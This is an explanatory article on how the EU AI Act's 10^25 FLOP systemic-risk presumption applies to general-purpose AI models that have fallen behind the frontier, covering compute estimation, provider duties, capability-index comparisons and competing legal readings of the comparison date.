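# When AI models above the EU's 10^25 FLOP line fall behind the frontier

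## The 10^25 line and the duties it triggers

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and began to apply in stages in February 2025. Most of its chapters govern AI systems, meaning finished products such as a recruitment tool or a chatbot. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Examples are OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models. The European Commission supervises the providers of these models through its AI Office.

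Chapter V has two tiers of duties. Every provider has some documentation and transparency duties, and providers of models with "systemic risk" have further safety and security duties. The tier depends first on how much compute was used to train the model. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations is among the most advanced. That threshold has not changed since legislators set it, but the most advanced models have improved, so a provider whose model has fallen behind may reasonably ask whether the model still belongs in the upper tier.

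### Counting the operations

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one addition or one multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Training compute is the cumulative number of these operations that go into training a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), from here on the Guidelines, offer providers two ways to estimate it. For many large language models a rule of thumb is enough:

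C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training run. A model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10^25 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

The provider multiplies the number of chips (N) by the seconds of use (L), the peak speed of each chip (H) and the share of that speed the run achieves (U). In one worked example, the Commission uses Nvidia's H100 chip, with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, and assumes the run achieves half of that. On those figures, 10,000 chips would reach the line in a little over three weeks.

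As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. That covers pre-training (the long first run on a mass of data), later fine-tuning, and the generation of synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the provider discarded. Providers can leave out safety testing, failed experiments, and the compute used to train a "parent" model from which a smaller one learns by distillation. Leaving out the parent's compute is a fairly large omission, since a distilled model may inherit much of its parent's ability while its own count stays low. Estimates need only be accurate to within 30%.

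The Commission also treats anything a provider does to a model after pre-training as part of the same model's lifecycle. Fine-tuning after release therefore adds to the model's total training compute and can push it over the line when it is already on the market. Because the total is cumulative, the model cannot later drop back below the line.

### Two definitions and two ways into the class

The upper tier depends on two definitions. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with other models, without giving a number, as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that can spread at scale through the products built on them. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach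 or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

The second definition depends on the first, so a model without high-impact capabilities does not present systemic risk in the Act's sense, however much harm it may cause. The Commission accepts this inference in the Guidelines.

Under Article 51(1), in the consolidated wording on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model can enter the class in two ways. Point (a) covers models with high-impact capabilities, which providers and the Commission are to evaluate with suitable technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks. Point (b) covers models that the Commission decides have equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The Commission can make that decision on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent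 experts. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII, such as model size, compute, benchmark results and number of users.

Under Article 51(2), a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have the capabilities point (a) requires. No benchmark is needed first, and a provider that disputes the presumption must produce evidence against it. No presumption applies below the line. A model trained with less compute could in principle match the frontier and so meet point (a), but the Commission has yet to specify the tools for showing this. In the Commission's reading, a provider currently has to notify it only when a model crosses the line or when the provider makes a sufficiently large modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. Designation is therefore the realistic route by which a capable model below 10^25 FLOP would enter the systemic-risk category.

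The European Commission's *Article 52* page gives the deadline for notification as two weeks after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". Companies plan large training runs and reserve the chips in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before pre-training begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the two weeks start then, quite possibly months before there is a finished model to test. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider reached it. The provider may also attach arguments that its model should, exceptionally, stay out of the class.

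A good deal turns on which way a model came in:

| | Classification | Designation |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 51(1)(a), with the presumption in Article 51(2) | Article 51(1)(b) and Article 52(4) |
| What brings the model in | Meeting the legal condition; no decision needed | A Commission decision based on Annex XIII |
| Who acts first | The provider, by notifying | The Commission |
| When the extra duties start | When the model meets the condition | When the Commission informs the provider |
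| How the provider can contest it | Arguments sent with the notification, Article 52(2) | Reassessment request, at the earliest six months after the decision, Article 52(5) |

The case of a provider that fails to notify fits neither column neatly. The Commission may then designate the model under Article 52(1). The Guidelines also call this designation, but the duties date back to when the model met the condition. As worded, Article 52(5) gives a right to request reassessment only for designations under Article 52(4), so a provider that failed to notify may not have that right.

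### What the provider then has to do

All providers of general-purpose models must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Unless an open-source exemption applies, they must also keep technical documentation for the authorities and give information to the companies that build on their models. Article 55 adds four duties for systemic-risk models, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* summarises. The provider must:

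- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, which includes adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave);
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, along with their sources;
- track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay;
- protect both the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

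*EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the large-scale harms the Commission named when enforcement began include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

The Guidelines require a company to assess and mitigate the risks of each model continuously, throughout its development, availability on the market and use. A company with four systemic-risk models on sale must keep four assessments going, although it can reuse some of its policies across them.

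Entering the systemic-risk class adds more duties for open-source developers than for others. The provider of a model under a genuinely free and open-source licence, with public weights and no monetisation, is normally exempt from both documentation duties and, if it is based outside the EU, from the duty to appoint a representative there. It still needs a copyright policy and a training summary. Once the model crosses the 10^25 line into the systemic-risk class, the provider loses all of these exemptions and must also comply with Article 55.

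Providers can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 or by other adequate means. Those that stay outside the Code have to explain how their own measures satisfy the law and can expect more requests for information. Formal technical standards would give providers a stronger legal footing, because meeting them would create a presumption of conformity. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline by its research service, reports that as of October 2026 the Commission had not yet asked the standards bodies to write any for general-purpose models.

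Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million. The Commission can also demand information, conduct its own evaluation of a model, require mitigation measures and order a recall.

### Three dates

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission could also decide on classification and designation from that date, but it could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. Providers of legacy models, those already on the EU market before 2 August 2025, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's overview page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, sets out the same timetable. Many of the models most likely to have fallen behind are legacy models, so their providers do not yet have to comply.

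The AI Office soon used its new powers, sending its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, while the lawyer Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One set of requests concerned safety, security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. Whether a model belongs in the upper tier therefore now has financial consequences.

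### What changed in 2026, and what the Guidelines are worth

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and added two prohibitions, but it did not change the systemic-risk class or the 10^25 line. Its amendments skip from Article 50 to Article 56, so Articles 51 to 55 remain as adopted in 2024. In Article 3, it changed only the definition of a safety component and added two definitions of company size, so the definitions of high-impact capabilities and systemic risk are also the same.

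The amendment gave the AI Office the power to impose periodic penalty payments. The new Articles 75a to 75d concern certain AI systems, including those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A large developer could face such payments over its chatbot, but the articles do not extend them to its Article 55 duties. The online explainer *Digital Omnibus on AI* seems wrong to describe the power as one over model providers.

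Much of the practical detail above comes from the Guidelines, which do not bind providers. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the interpretation in the Guidelines, so a provider has good reason to plan around them even where it thinks a court might disagree. The Commission has promised to review the Guidelines when experience, technology or the market requires it, and may amend or withdraw them.

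The Commission approved the content of the draft guidelines on 18 July 2025. A law-firm note on Mondaq dates guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026, which is probably a mistake. The download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the 2025 date and offers the text in all 24 official languages, along with the communication approving it. The page lists no separate act of formal adoption and no second edition.

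The July 2025 version is the one to work from, but it still describes a Commission power to give a code of practice general validity across the EU. The Omnibus removed that power when it replaced Article 56(6), and a 2026 revision would presumably have reflected the change.

### A fixed number for a moving comparison

Negotiators settled on 10^25 FLOP in late 2023. Article 51 gives no derivation of the number, but the timing largely explains it. The best-known frontier model was OpenAI's GPT-4, released that March. OpenAI had not disclosed its training compute, but outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a 10^25 threshold covered GPT-4 and very few other models. A company could also work out whether its model would be covered before training had finished, which no capability test allows.

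The 10^25 figure described the 2023 frontier reasonably well. But Article 3(64) refers to the most advanced models without specifying a year, and the European Commission expects the level of capability that counts as high-impact "to change over time". A model's compute count does not change as the frontier moves. If the estimate for GPT-4 is right, that model will still be at twice the line in 2030, whatever other models can do by then.

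As training runs grow, a new model can also pass 10^25 FLOP without ever having been near the frontier. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has the original figure. Until that changes, a provider can be required to notify the Commission of a model, evaluate it and secure it as one of the most advanced in the world, even when its benchmark results are far below those of the leading models.

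## Measuring how far a model has fallen behind

The Act compares a model with the most advanced ones but gives no unit for the distance between them. A provider can express that distance as a ratio of training compute, as points on a capability index, or as the number of months since the frontier was at the model's level. Most of the public data for all three measures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates how much compute developers use and tracks how well their models perform. The Commission has not adopted any of these measures, so a provider that relies on one also has to explain why it is good evidence.

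### Compute against the largest known run

The compute ratio takes one division:

R = compute of the largest known run ÷ compute of the model

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient example because its training compute is unusually easy to estimate. Epoch AI used its parameter count and training data size to estimate about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. The largest training run with a published estimate is xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The ratio of Grok 4's compute to Llama's is therefore about 13, compared with 50 for a model exactly on the 10^25 line.

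Llama 3.1 405B fell behind quickly. When it came out, the largest training run on the institute's list, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, had used only about a third more compute. Seven months later xAI released Grok 3, trained with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which accounts for most of the gap.

To turn a ratio into time, a provider needs a growth rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated in November, gives fivefold growth a year for frontier language models since 2020, which means a doubling every 5.2 months. If frontier compute grows by a factor of g each year, a model that started at the frontier is R times behind after t years, where

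t = log R ÷ log g

For a model ten times behind, the formula gives log 10 ÷ log 5, or about 1.4 years. For Llama's ratio of 13 it gives 1.6 years, but Grok 4 came out only one year after Llama. The formula describes the average trend, and individual releases can easily be half a year off it.

The published growth rates are fairly close. Epoch AI's central estimate is 5 times a year, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. One of its earlier studies, which looked at notable models, frontier models and the top models of leading companies, found 4 to 5 times, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used 4.6. Some of the spread comes from different start years and different groups of models. "Frontier" also has a narrower meaning in this data than in the Act. Epoch AI uses it for models that were in the top ten by training compute when they were released, whether or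 not they were among the most capable.

There are better reasons to doubt that the trend will continue. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of recent growth to longer training runs, and runs much longer than a year look unlikely. Without that third, growth would fall to roughly 3 times a year. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is also growing more slowly than the trend, at 2.5 times a year according to Epoch AI, so the largest run would have to last longer or take a bigger share of the supply every year to sustain the trend.

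| Yearly growth in frontier compute | Basis | Time until a frontier model is ten times behind |
|---|---|---|
| 6× | Upper end of the 90% interval | 15 months |
| 5× | Central estimate since 2020 | 17 months |
| 4.6× | Median scenario of the 2025 forecast | 18 months |
| 4× | Lower end of the 90% interval | 20 months |
| 3× | Rough figure if runs stop getting longer | 25 months |

A crude check on individual models gives a figure near the bottom of the interval. Grok 4 came out 28 months after GPT-4 and used about 24 times as much compute, which works out to growth of 3.9 times a year. Spending data suggest faster growth. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in compute spending at 4 times a year for Anthropic and 3 times for OpenAI, and each dollar spent on chips buys about 49% more performance every year. Multiplying these rates gives compute growth of 4.5 to 6 times a year, though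 much of that compute will go to serving customers rather than training.

The larger problem is that the frontier figure in the ratio is out of date. Nobody appears to have published a compute estimate for the closed frontier models of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If growth has stayed at fivefold a year since Grok 4, the largest run in December 2026 would be near 5 × 10^27 FLOP, about 130 times the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B. A provider should not present this extrapolation as a measurement, but it can say that the ratio is at least 13, since the largest actual run cannot be smaller than the largest known one.

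Even the minimum depends on an outside estimate. Epoch AI considers its "Confident" compute records accurate to within a factor of 3, its "Likely" records to within a factor of 10, and its "Speculative" records to within a factor of 30. If the Grok 4 figure is accurate to within a factor of 3, Llama's ratio could be anywhere from about 4 to about 40. The Commission expects a provider to know its own compute to within 30%, but no provider can know a competitor's compute that precisely.

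### Points on a capability index

The Act uses compute only as a proxy for capability. Individual benchmarks measure capability more directly, but they can no longer separate the leading models once those models score close to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks, nearly 40 at its launch, into one scale. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that gives the expected score for a model at each index value. Models are tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks, so the index can compare an old model with a new one even if no benchmark was run on both.

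The ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* puts Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so a 20-point gap is the difference between the leading models of June 2024 and August 2025.

In a table running to August 2026, Epoch AI scores Llama 3.1 405B at 129.0 and the leader, Claude Fable 5, at 162.5. The gap between Llama and the leading model has grown from one point at Llama's release to 33.5 points. The leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, 33.5 points is about 2.4 years of progress. Non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year.

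The table also gives 90% confidence intervals, which matter for models near the top. Llama's interval runs from 124.7 to 130.8 and Fable 5's from 159.3 to 165.8, a gap of more than 28 points that can't reasonably be attributed to noise. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, is five points behind Fable 5, and their intervals just touch. Claude Opus 5 is less than a point behind, and its interval covers almost the same range as Fable 5's. A provider whose model is two or three points behind the leader would struggle to show from the index alone that it is behind.

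Both scores should come from the same edition of the index, because a model's score can change between editions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161 in the August table and 162 in a September summary. In November, Epoch AI moved the index to a new statistical model, which it says gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. By then, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top.

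A single general score can also hide strengths in one field. In September, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, GPT-6 Astra led the general index with 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164 and set a record of 170 on the mathematics version, but it trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering by 164 to 167. Article 3(64) uses the plural "capabilities" and does not mention an average. A provider with a specialised model should therefore check the model's strongest field before claiming that it has fallen behind.

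### The lag in months

The lag is the time since the frontier was at the model's level, measured with the same scores. The provider finds the date when a leading model first scored at least as high as its own model, then counts the months from that date to the date of comparison. For Llama 3.1 405B, that date is June 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out, so the lag in December 2026 is 30 months. The provider can calculate this without a compute estimate or a score for the current leader.

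The table below applies all of these measures to six models above the threshold, using Epoch AI's compute estimates and the August index scores. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative.

| Model | Compute (FLOP) | Times below Grok 4 | Index score | Points behind Claude Fable 5 | When the frontier reached that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 24 | 126.2 | 36.3 | March 2023 (45 months ago) |
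| Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 24 | 127.5 | 35.0 | April 2024 (32 months ago) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 13 | 129.0 | 33.5 | June 2024 (30 months ago) |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 8 | 137.6 | 24.9 | December 2024 (24 months ago) |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 1.1 | 139.1 | 23.4 | December 2024 (24 months ago) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 3 | 143.0 | 19.5 | March 2025 (21 months ago) |

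The measures roughly agree for most of these models, but not for Grok 3. It used about as much compute as the largest known training run, yet it is 23 points and two years behind on capability. Its provider could not use the compute ratio alone to argue that the model has fallen behind.

Measuring the lag in months can mislead in a different way, because the frontier does not move at a steady pace. GPT-4's lag is 15 months longer than Llama's, but its score is less than three points lower. For more than a year after GPT-4 appeared, the leading models improved on it only slightly. A provider that quotes the longer lag without the score would make its model sound more outdated than it is.

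A model can also be well behind the frontier when it comes out. Mistral Medium 3.5, released in April 2026, scored 142.5 in Epoch AI's table, a level OpenAI's o1 had reached 16 months earlier.

### When less compute does not mean less capability

The passage of time helps a provider with an old model, but it has an opposite effect for new models. Developers keep finding better training methods, so new models trained with 10^25 FLOP become more capable each year.

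Epoch AI cites estimates that the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. Over the three years since negotiators settled on the threshold, that would compound to a factor of about 6 to 150. On those figures, a new training run of 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 could match a late-2023 run of 6 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, and even the low end of that range is well above GPT-4's training compute.

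None of this helps a model that has already finished training. Llama 3.1 405B uses the methods of 2024, while its newest competitors have more compute and better methods. If the two factors multiply, the frontier's effective compute grows by 9 to 26 times a year, and an unchanged model is ten times behind in 8 to 13 months rather than 17. That range is too wide for a precise claim, but the raw compute ratio probably understates how far an old model has fallen behind. It overstates the distance for a new model with modest compute and current methods.

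Compute and capability can be only loosely linked, as three models from February 2025 show. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with a plausible range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26. GPT-4.5 used nearly twice that central estimate, and Grok 3 used more than 13 times that estimate. Yet Claude had the highest index score of the three, at 141.8, compared with 139.1 for Grok 3 and 137.6 for GPT-4.5. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, scored 139.7 and is not on the list of models above 10^25 FLOP.

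GPT-5 is the best-known case. It came out five months after GPT-4.5 and scored 12 points higher, yet outside analysts think OpenAI used less compute to train it. OpenAI has not confirmed the training compute for either model. GPT-5 probably scored higher because OpenAI put more of its effort into training it to reason after pre-training, and because it uses more compute each time it answers. Compute used for answering does not count towards the threshold.

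Leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have also trailed the frontier by months. Many of the strongest come from Chinese developers, who probably have less compute than the leading American companies. Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on its release in July 2026, a level the frontier had passed in March, so it was a little over four months behind. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 152.0 in June, which put it about seven months behind. In cyber capabilities, Epoch AI found in October that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

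These lags are short compared with the 20 to 45 months in the table above. Without compute figures for the models concerned, nobody can say how much of the catching up came from efficiency and how much from larger training runs. Still, a provider that points only to a large compute ratio has shown that others used more compute for training, and the Commission could fairly answer that the provider's model may be nearly as capable anyway.

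### How many models are above the line

Secondary accounts differ on how many models have passed 10^25 FLOP, with some giving 12 and others over 30. Epoch AI's own count is 33. It believes another 22 are below the line but cannot confidently rule them out. The 33 models come from 12 developers, which probably explains the lower figure.

The count of 33 is approximate. The researchers went through recent releases, leaderboards and popular downloads, then estimated the compute for each candidate. Where a developer had published too little, they often inferred compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when they tested it on models with known compute. Eight of the 33 have no numerical estimate, only a judgement that they are probably above the line. Llama 4 Behemoth, also on the list, was still in training. The list covers models worldwide, while the Act's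 duties apply only to models on the EU market. It also stops in mid-2025, before Grok 4, so the number today is certainly higher.

Of the 25 models with a compute figure, 19 used less than a tenth of Grok 4's compute. By that measure, most of the models known to be above the line were already well behind in the summer of 2025.

In 2025, Epoch AI forecast how many models would exceed various thresholds of training compute. It projected the size of the largest training run from investment, chip performance per dollar and the length of training. It then assumed that each year's new models would be distributed below that maximum as they had been in the past, and counted those above each threshold. For 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU threshold, it projected about 10 models by the start of 2026, 30 by 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure drops to 61 if investment stalls and rises to 528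 if it booms.

Another group of forecasters estimated how many models will exceed the EU's own line. They used records for 2017 to 2023 from the institute's database of notable models to project how each year's releases would be distributed by training compute up to 2028, then counted the models above each threshold. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 FLOP (45 to 148). They also expect each year to add more models than the year before, which would increase the AI Office's caseload.

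Epoch's median forecast reaches 80 models above 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2028, and the other group's reaches 81 at the end of that year. This one-year difference is well within the uncertainty of either forecast, and there are too few compute figures from 2026 to tell yet which is more accurate.

Both may be too low for the EU threshold in particular, because they rely on a database of notable models, and a model far below the frontier is less likely to count as notable. Epoch AI warns that two or three orders of magnitude below the frontier, the true total could be four or more times its projection. In its median scenario, the first model above 10^28 FLOP arrives in 2028, which would put 10^25 three orders of magnitude below the frontier.

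A threshold that moves with the largest run gives very different counts. The second group of forecasters also estimated how many new models would be within a factor of ten of the largest run to date, and their median was only 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028. Epoch's median scenario is similar, with 11 in 2030, although its scenarios range from 3 to 56. The comparison suggests that most of the growth in the EU's count will come from models trained with far less compute than the largest runs of their time.

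## Choosing the date at which a model is compared with the frontier

When Llama 3.1 405B was released in July 2024, it was one point behind the leader on Epoch AI's index. By August 2026, it was 33.5 points behind. Whether it has high-impact capabilities therefore depends on the date of the comparison. The Act's definition, as worded on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, doesn't give a date and refers only to capabilities "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models".

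Written as an inequality, the test is:

c ≥ F(T)

Here c is the model's capability and F(T) is the level of the most advanced models at date T. There are three plausible choices for T:

- On the adoption reading, T is the summer of 2024, when the EU adopted the Act and it entered into force. Every model faces the same level, permanently.
- On the notification reading, T is the date when the provider notifies the Commission of the model or places it on the market. Each model has its own level, which stays the same for the rest of its life.
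- On the continuous reading, T is always the present. The level keeps rising, and a model that once met it can fall short later.

The Act also does not specify how close a model must be to the leaders to "match" them. This matters much more for a model three points behind than for one 30 points behind.

### The frontier of 2024

The adoption reading would give providers certainty. It is also somewhat intuitive, since a capability that worried legislators in 2024 does not become harmless when a better model comes out.

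The main textual support for comparing a model with the frontier as it stood when the Act entered into force is in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. Recitals are not binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles. *Recital 111*, on the European Commission's website, mentions the state of the art on the date the Act entered into force. In context, though, that phrase explains why legislators chose training compute as an approximation of capability. The date applies to that choice of measure and does not fix the level against which models are compared. The recital also describes the compute figure as an "initial threshold" that should be adjusted over time.

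The Commission's duty under Article 51(3) to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art is a bigger obstacle to the adoption reading. A defender of that reading could answer that the compute figure has to move to track a fixed level of capability. As training methods improve, a developer needs less compute to reach the 2024 level, so the Commission would lower the number. This answer accounts for algorithmic improvements, one of the two examples in the article's text on the European Commission's page, but not for the other, increased hardware efficiency. Better chips make each operation cheaper without changing how much capability a given number of operations produces, so they are relevant only if the threshold is supposed to keep up with what leading developers can afford to train.

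The adoption reading would also produce odd results. It would count DeepSeek-R1 as having high-impact capabilities because it scored almost ten points more than the leading model of summer 2024, even though it is not on Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP. More models would pass the 2024 level each year, so "the most advanced models" would eventually include fairly ordinary ones.

The European Commission rejects this reading in paragraph 38 of the Guidelines. It expects the level that counts as high-impact to change "as capabilities increase and risks evolve", and does not read the definition as referring to a fixed level of capabilities. The Court of Justice could disagree, but very little in the Act would lead it to.

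### The frontier at notification

Paragraph 39 covers rebuttals, the arguments a provider can attach to its notification. The Commission will assess whether the model is "amongst the most advanced models at the time of notification". It will consider how strongly the model's training compute suggests this, including how far it exceeds the threshold, and other evidence such as achieved or forecast benchmark scores.

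This fits the procedure in the Act. Under Article 52(2), as the European Commission reproduces it, the provider presents its arguments "with its notification". *Recital 112*, on ai-act-law.eu, also places these arguments in the context of the notification, and explains that the date is early because the information helps the AI Office anticipate new systemic-risk models before they reach the market. The two-week deadline for notifying also needs a starting point, so legislators must have thought of the condition as something a model meets on a particular day.

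If a model were compared with the frontier only once, its provider would benefit from having a result that no competitor's later release could change. The AI Office would also not have to repeat the comparison.

But a provider often has to notify before it has finished training the model, so notification and market placement can be far apart. If the model goes on sale nine months after notification, a frontier rising by 14 points a year will have moved by about 10 points. Read literally, paragraph 39 compares the finished model's expected scores with those of competitors that will be out of date by the time it is finished. That makes a rebuttal harder than a comparison on release day would. The European Commission softens this a little in its FAQ, which says it may consider new information that the provider submits after notification. The FAQ does not specify whether that includes information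 about other companies' models.

Recital 111 also says that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market. This supports testing the model later, but not necessarily comparing it with a later frontier.

If a provider never notified the Commission, its model has no notification date to use for the comparison. The text on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* page supports designating a model if the Commission did not know its status or if the provider failed to report it. When the provider failed to report, the duties are backdated, so the Commission would presumably have to reconstruct the frontier as it stood on the date the model met the condition.

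The notification reading can also treat a weaker model more strictly than a stronger one. A model that scored 129 and was near the frontier when its provider notified the Commission would stay in the class. Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 142.5 but was already 16 months behind the frontier when it came out, so Mistral could argue that the model was never in the class. The weaker model's provider might invoke equal treatment, a general principle of EU law, although the Commission could reply that the two models were in different positions when they came out.

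### The frontier at every later moment

Supporters of the continuous reading can start with the present tense in Article 51(1), which places a model in the class if "it has high impact capabilities". On a literal reading, a model that had those capabilities in 2024 but has since fallen far behind does not meet the condition.

This is only weak evidence, because legislators normally write conditions in the present tense. In Article 52(1), "meets the condition" describes an event that starts a two-week period. The presumption in Article 51(2) is also in the present tense, and it depends on a compute total that cannot fall. On any of the three readings, a model above 10^25 FLOP therefore remains presumed to be in the class until the Commission accepts otherwise or the threshold changes.

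The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from before the Code of Practice was finished, provides stronger support. It describes a systemic-risk model as "one of the most advanced models at that point in time", or one with an equivalent impact. It adds that the models in the class may change over time because of the evolving state of the art and "potential societal adaptation to increasingly advanced models". The reference to adaptation is hard to explain on the other readings. If society learns to cope with a level of capability, that is a reason to stop treating models at that level as systemic risks, not to add new models to the class. However, the document is older than the Guidelines, and the Commission did not repeat the point about adaptation in paragraph 38.

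The rules on designated models also suggest that status can change. Under Article 52(5), a provider can ask the Commission to reassess whether a designated model can "still" be considered to present systemic risks, and recital 111 uses the same word. Legislators evidently accepted that a model could stop presenting them. A provider could argue that the same must be true of classified models, since both categories depend on the same definition. The Commission could answer that legislators provided for a later review only for designated models, and could have done so for classified ones. Article 52(6) does not settle the matter, because it requires the Commission to keep its published list of systemic-risk models up to date, which could mean removing old models or only adding new ones.

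The continuous reading fits awkwardly with Article 52(2), which requires a provider to show that its model does not present systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics". A model is overtaken because of other companies' work, so being overtaken is not obviously one of its characteristics. But the Commission accepts in the Guidelines that a provider can rely on a lack of high-impact capabilities, and whether a model has those always depends on competing models.

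A model's own capability can also change. Later versions from the same pre-training run count as the same model, even under a new name, so an overtaken model could catch up after further training. On the continuous reading, it would then re-enter the class. The notification reading would need an additional rule for this case. The Commission has such a rule for models whose rebuttal it accepted, which requires the provider to notify again if the facts behind the acceptance change substantially.

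### What the Guidelines leave open for models notified earlier

Paragraphs 38 and 39 work well together for a new notification. The frontier level changes over time, and the Commission considers the level at the time the notification arrives. The paragraphs are much less helpful for a model already in the class.

Suppose a provider notified the Commission of a frontier model in September 2025 and did not contest its status. By December 2026 the frontier has advanced, as the Commission expected in paragraph 38 of the Guidelines, and the model no longer matches it. The provider might infer that its model has lost its high-impact capabilities, while the Commission might infer from paragraph 39 that the relevant comparison was made in September 2025 and the model's status hasn't changed since. Neither inference appears in the Guidelines.

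The surrounding paragraphs tend to support the Commission's side. In paragraph 27 the Commission explains that a model is in the class "from the moment" it meets one of the conditions, and it doesn't mention a moment when the model leaves. If the Commission rejects a rebuttal, it confirms the model's status. It requires a new notification when the facts behind an acceptance change, but the Guidelines contain no equivalent procedure for changes in the facts behind a rejection.

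The FAQ partly fills this gap. When the information about a model is uncertain, the Commission's decision on a rebuttal may set conditions for reassessing the model later. If it does, a provider that contested its status might be able to cite the later frontier. A provider that notified the Commission without any arguments would have no decision to reopen. Whether its duties can end in some other way is a separate question.

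### One model from 2024 to 2027

Llama 3.1 405B shows how much the choice of date affects the comparison. The assumptions are that Meta placed it on the EU market when it released it in July 2024 and that its index score stays at 129.0. The table compares that score with the leading score each August. The 2027 figure is a projection that adds 14 points to the leading score of August 2026.

| August | Leading score | Llama's gap | Adoption reading | Compared at market placement | Compared at notification, if Meta notifies that month | Continuous reading |
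|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 130 | 1 | In | In | In | In |
| 2025 | 150 | 21 | In | In | Out | Out |
| 2026 | 162.5 | 33.5 | In | In | Out | Out |
| 2027 | 176.5 (projected) | 47.5 | In | In | Out | Out |

"In" and "out" refer only to whether Llama's capabilities match those of the leading models. In 2024 the one-point gap was well within the index's margin of error, so Llama counts as a match. The 2024 row is hypothetical because the classification rules only began to apply in August 2025. In the later rows, "out" means that Meta would have a strong argument against the presumption, which still applies to Llama in every year because its training compute is above the 10^25 FLOP line.

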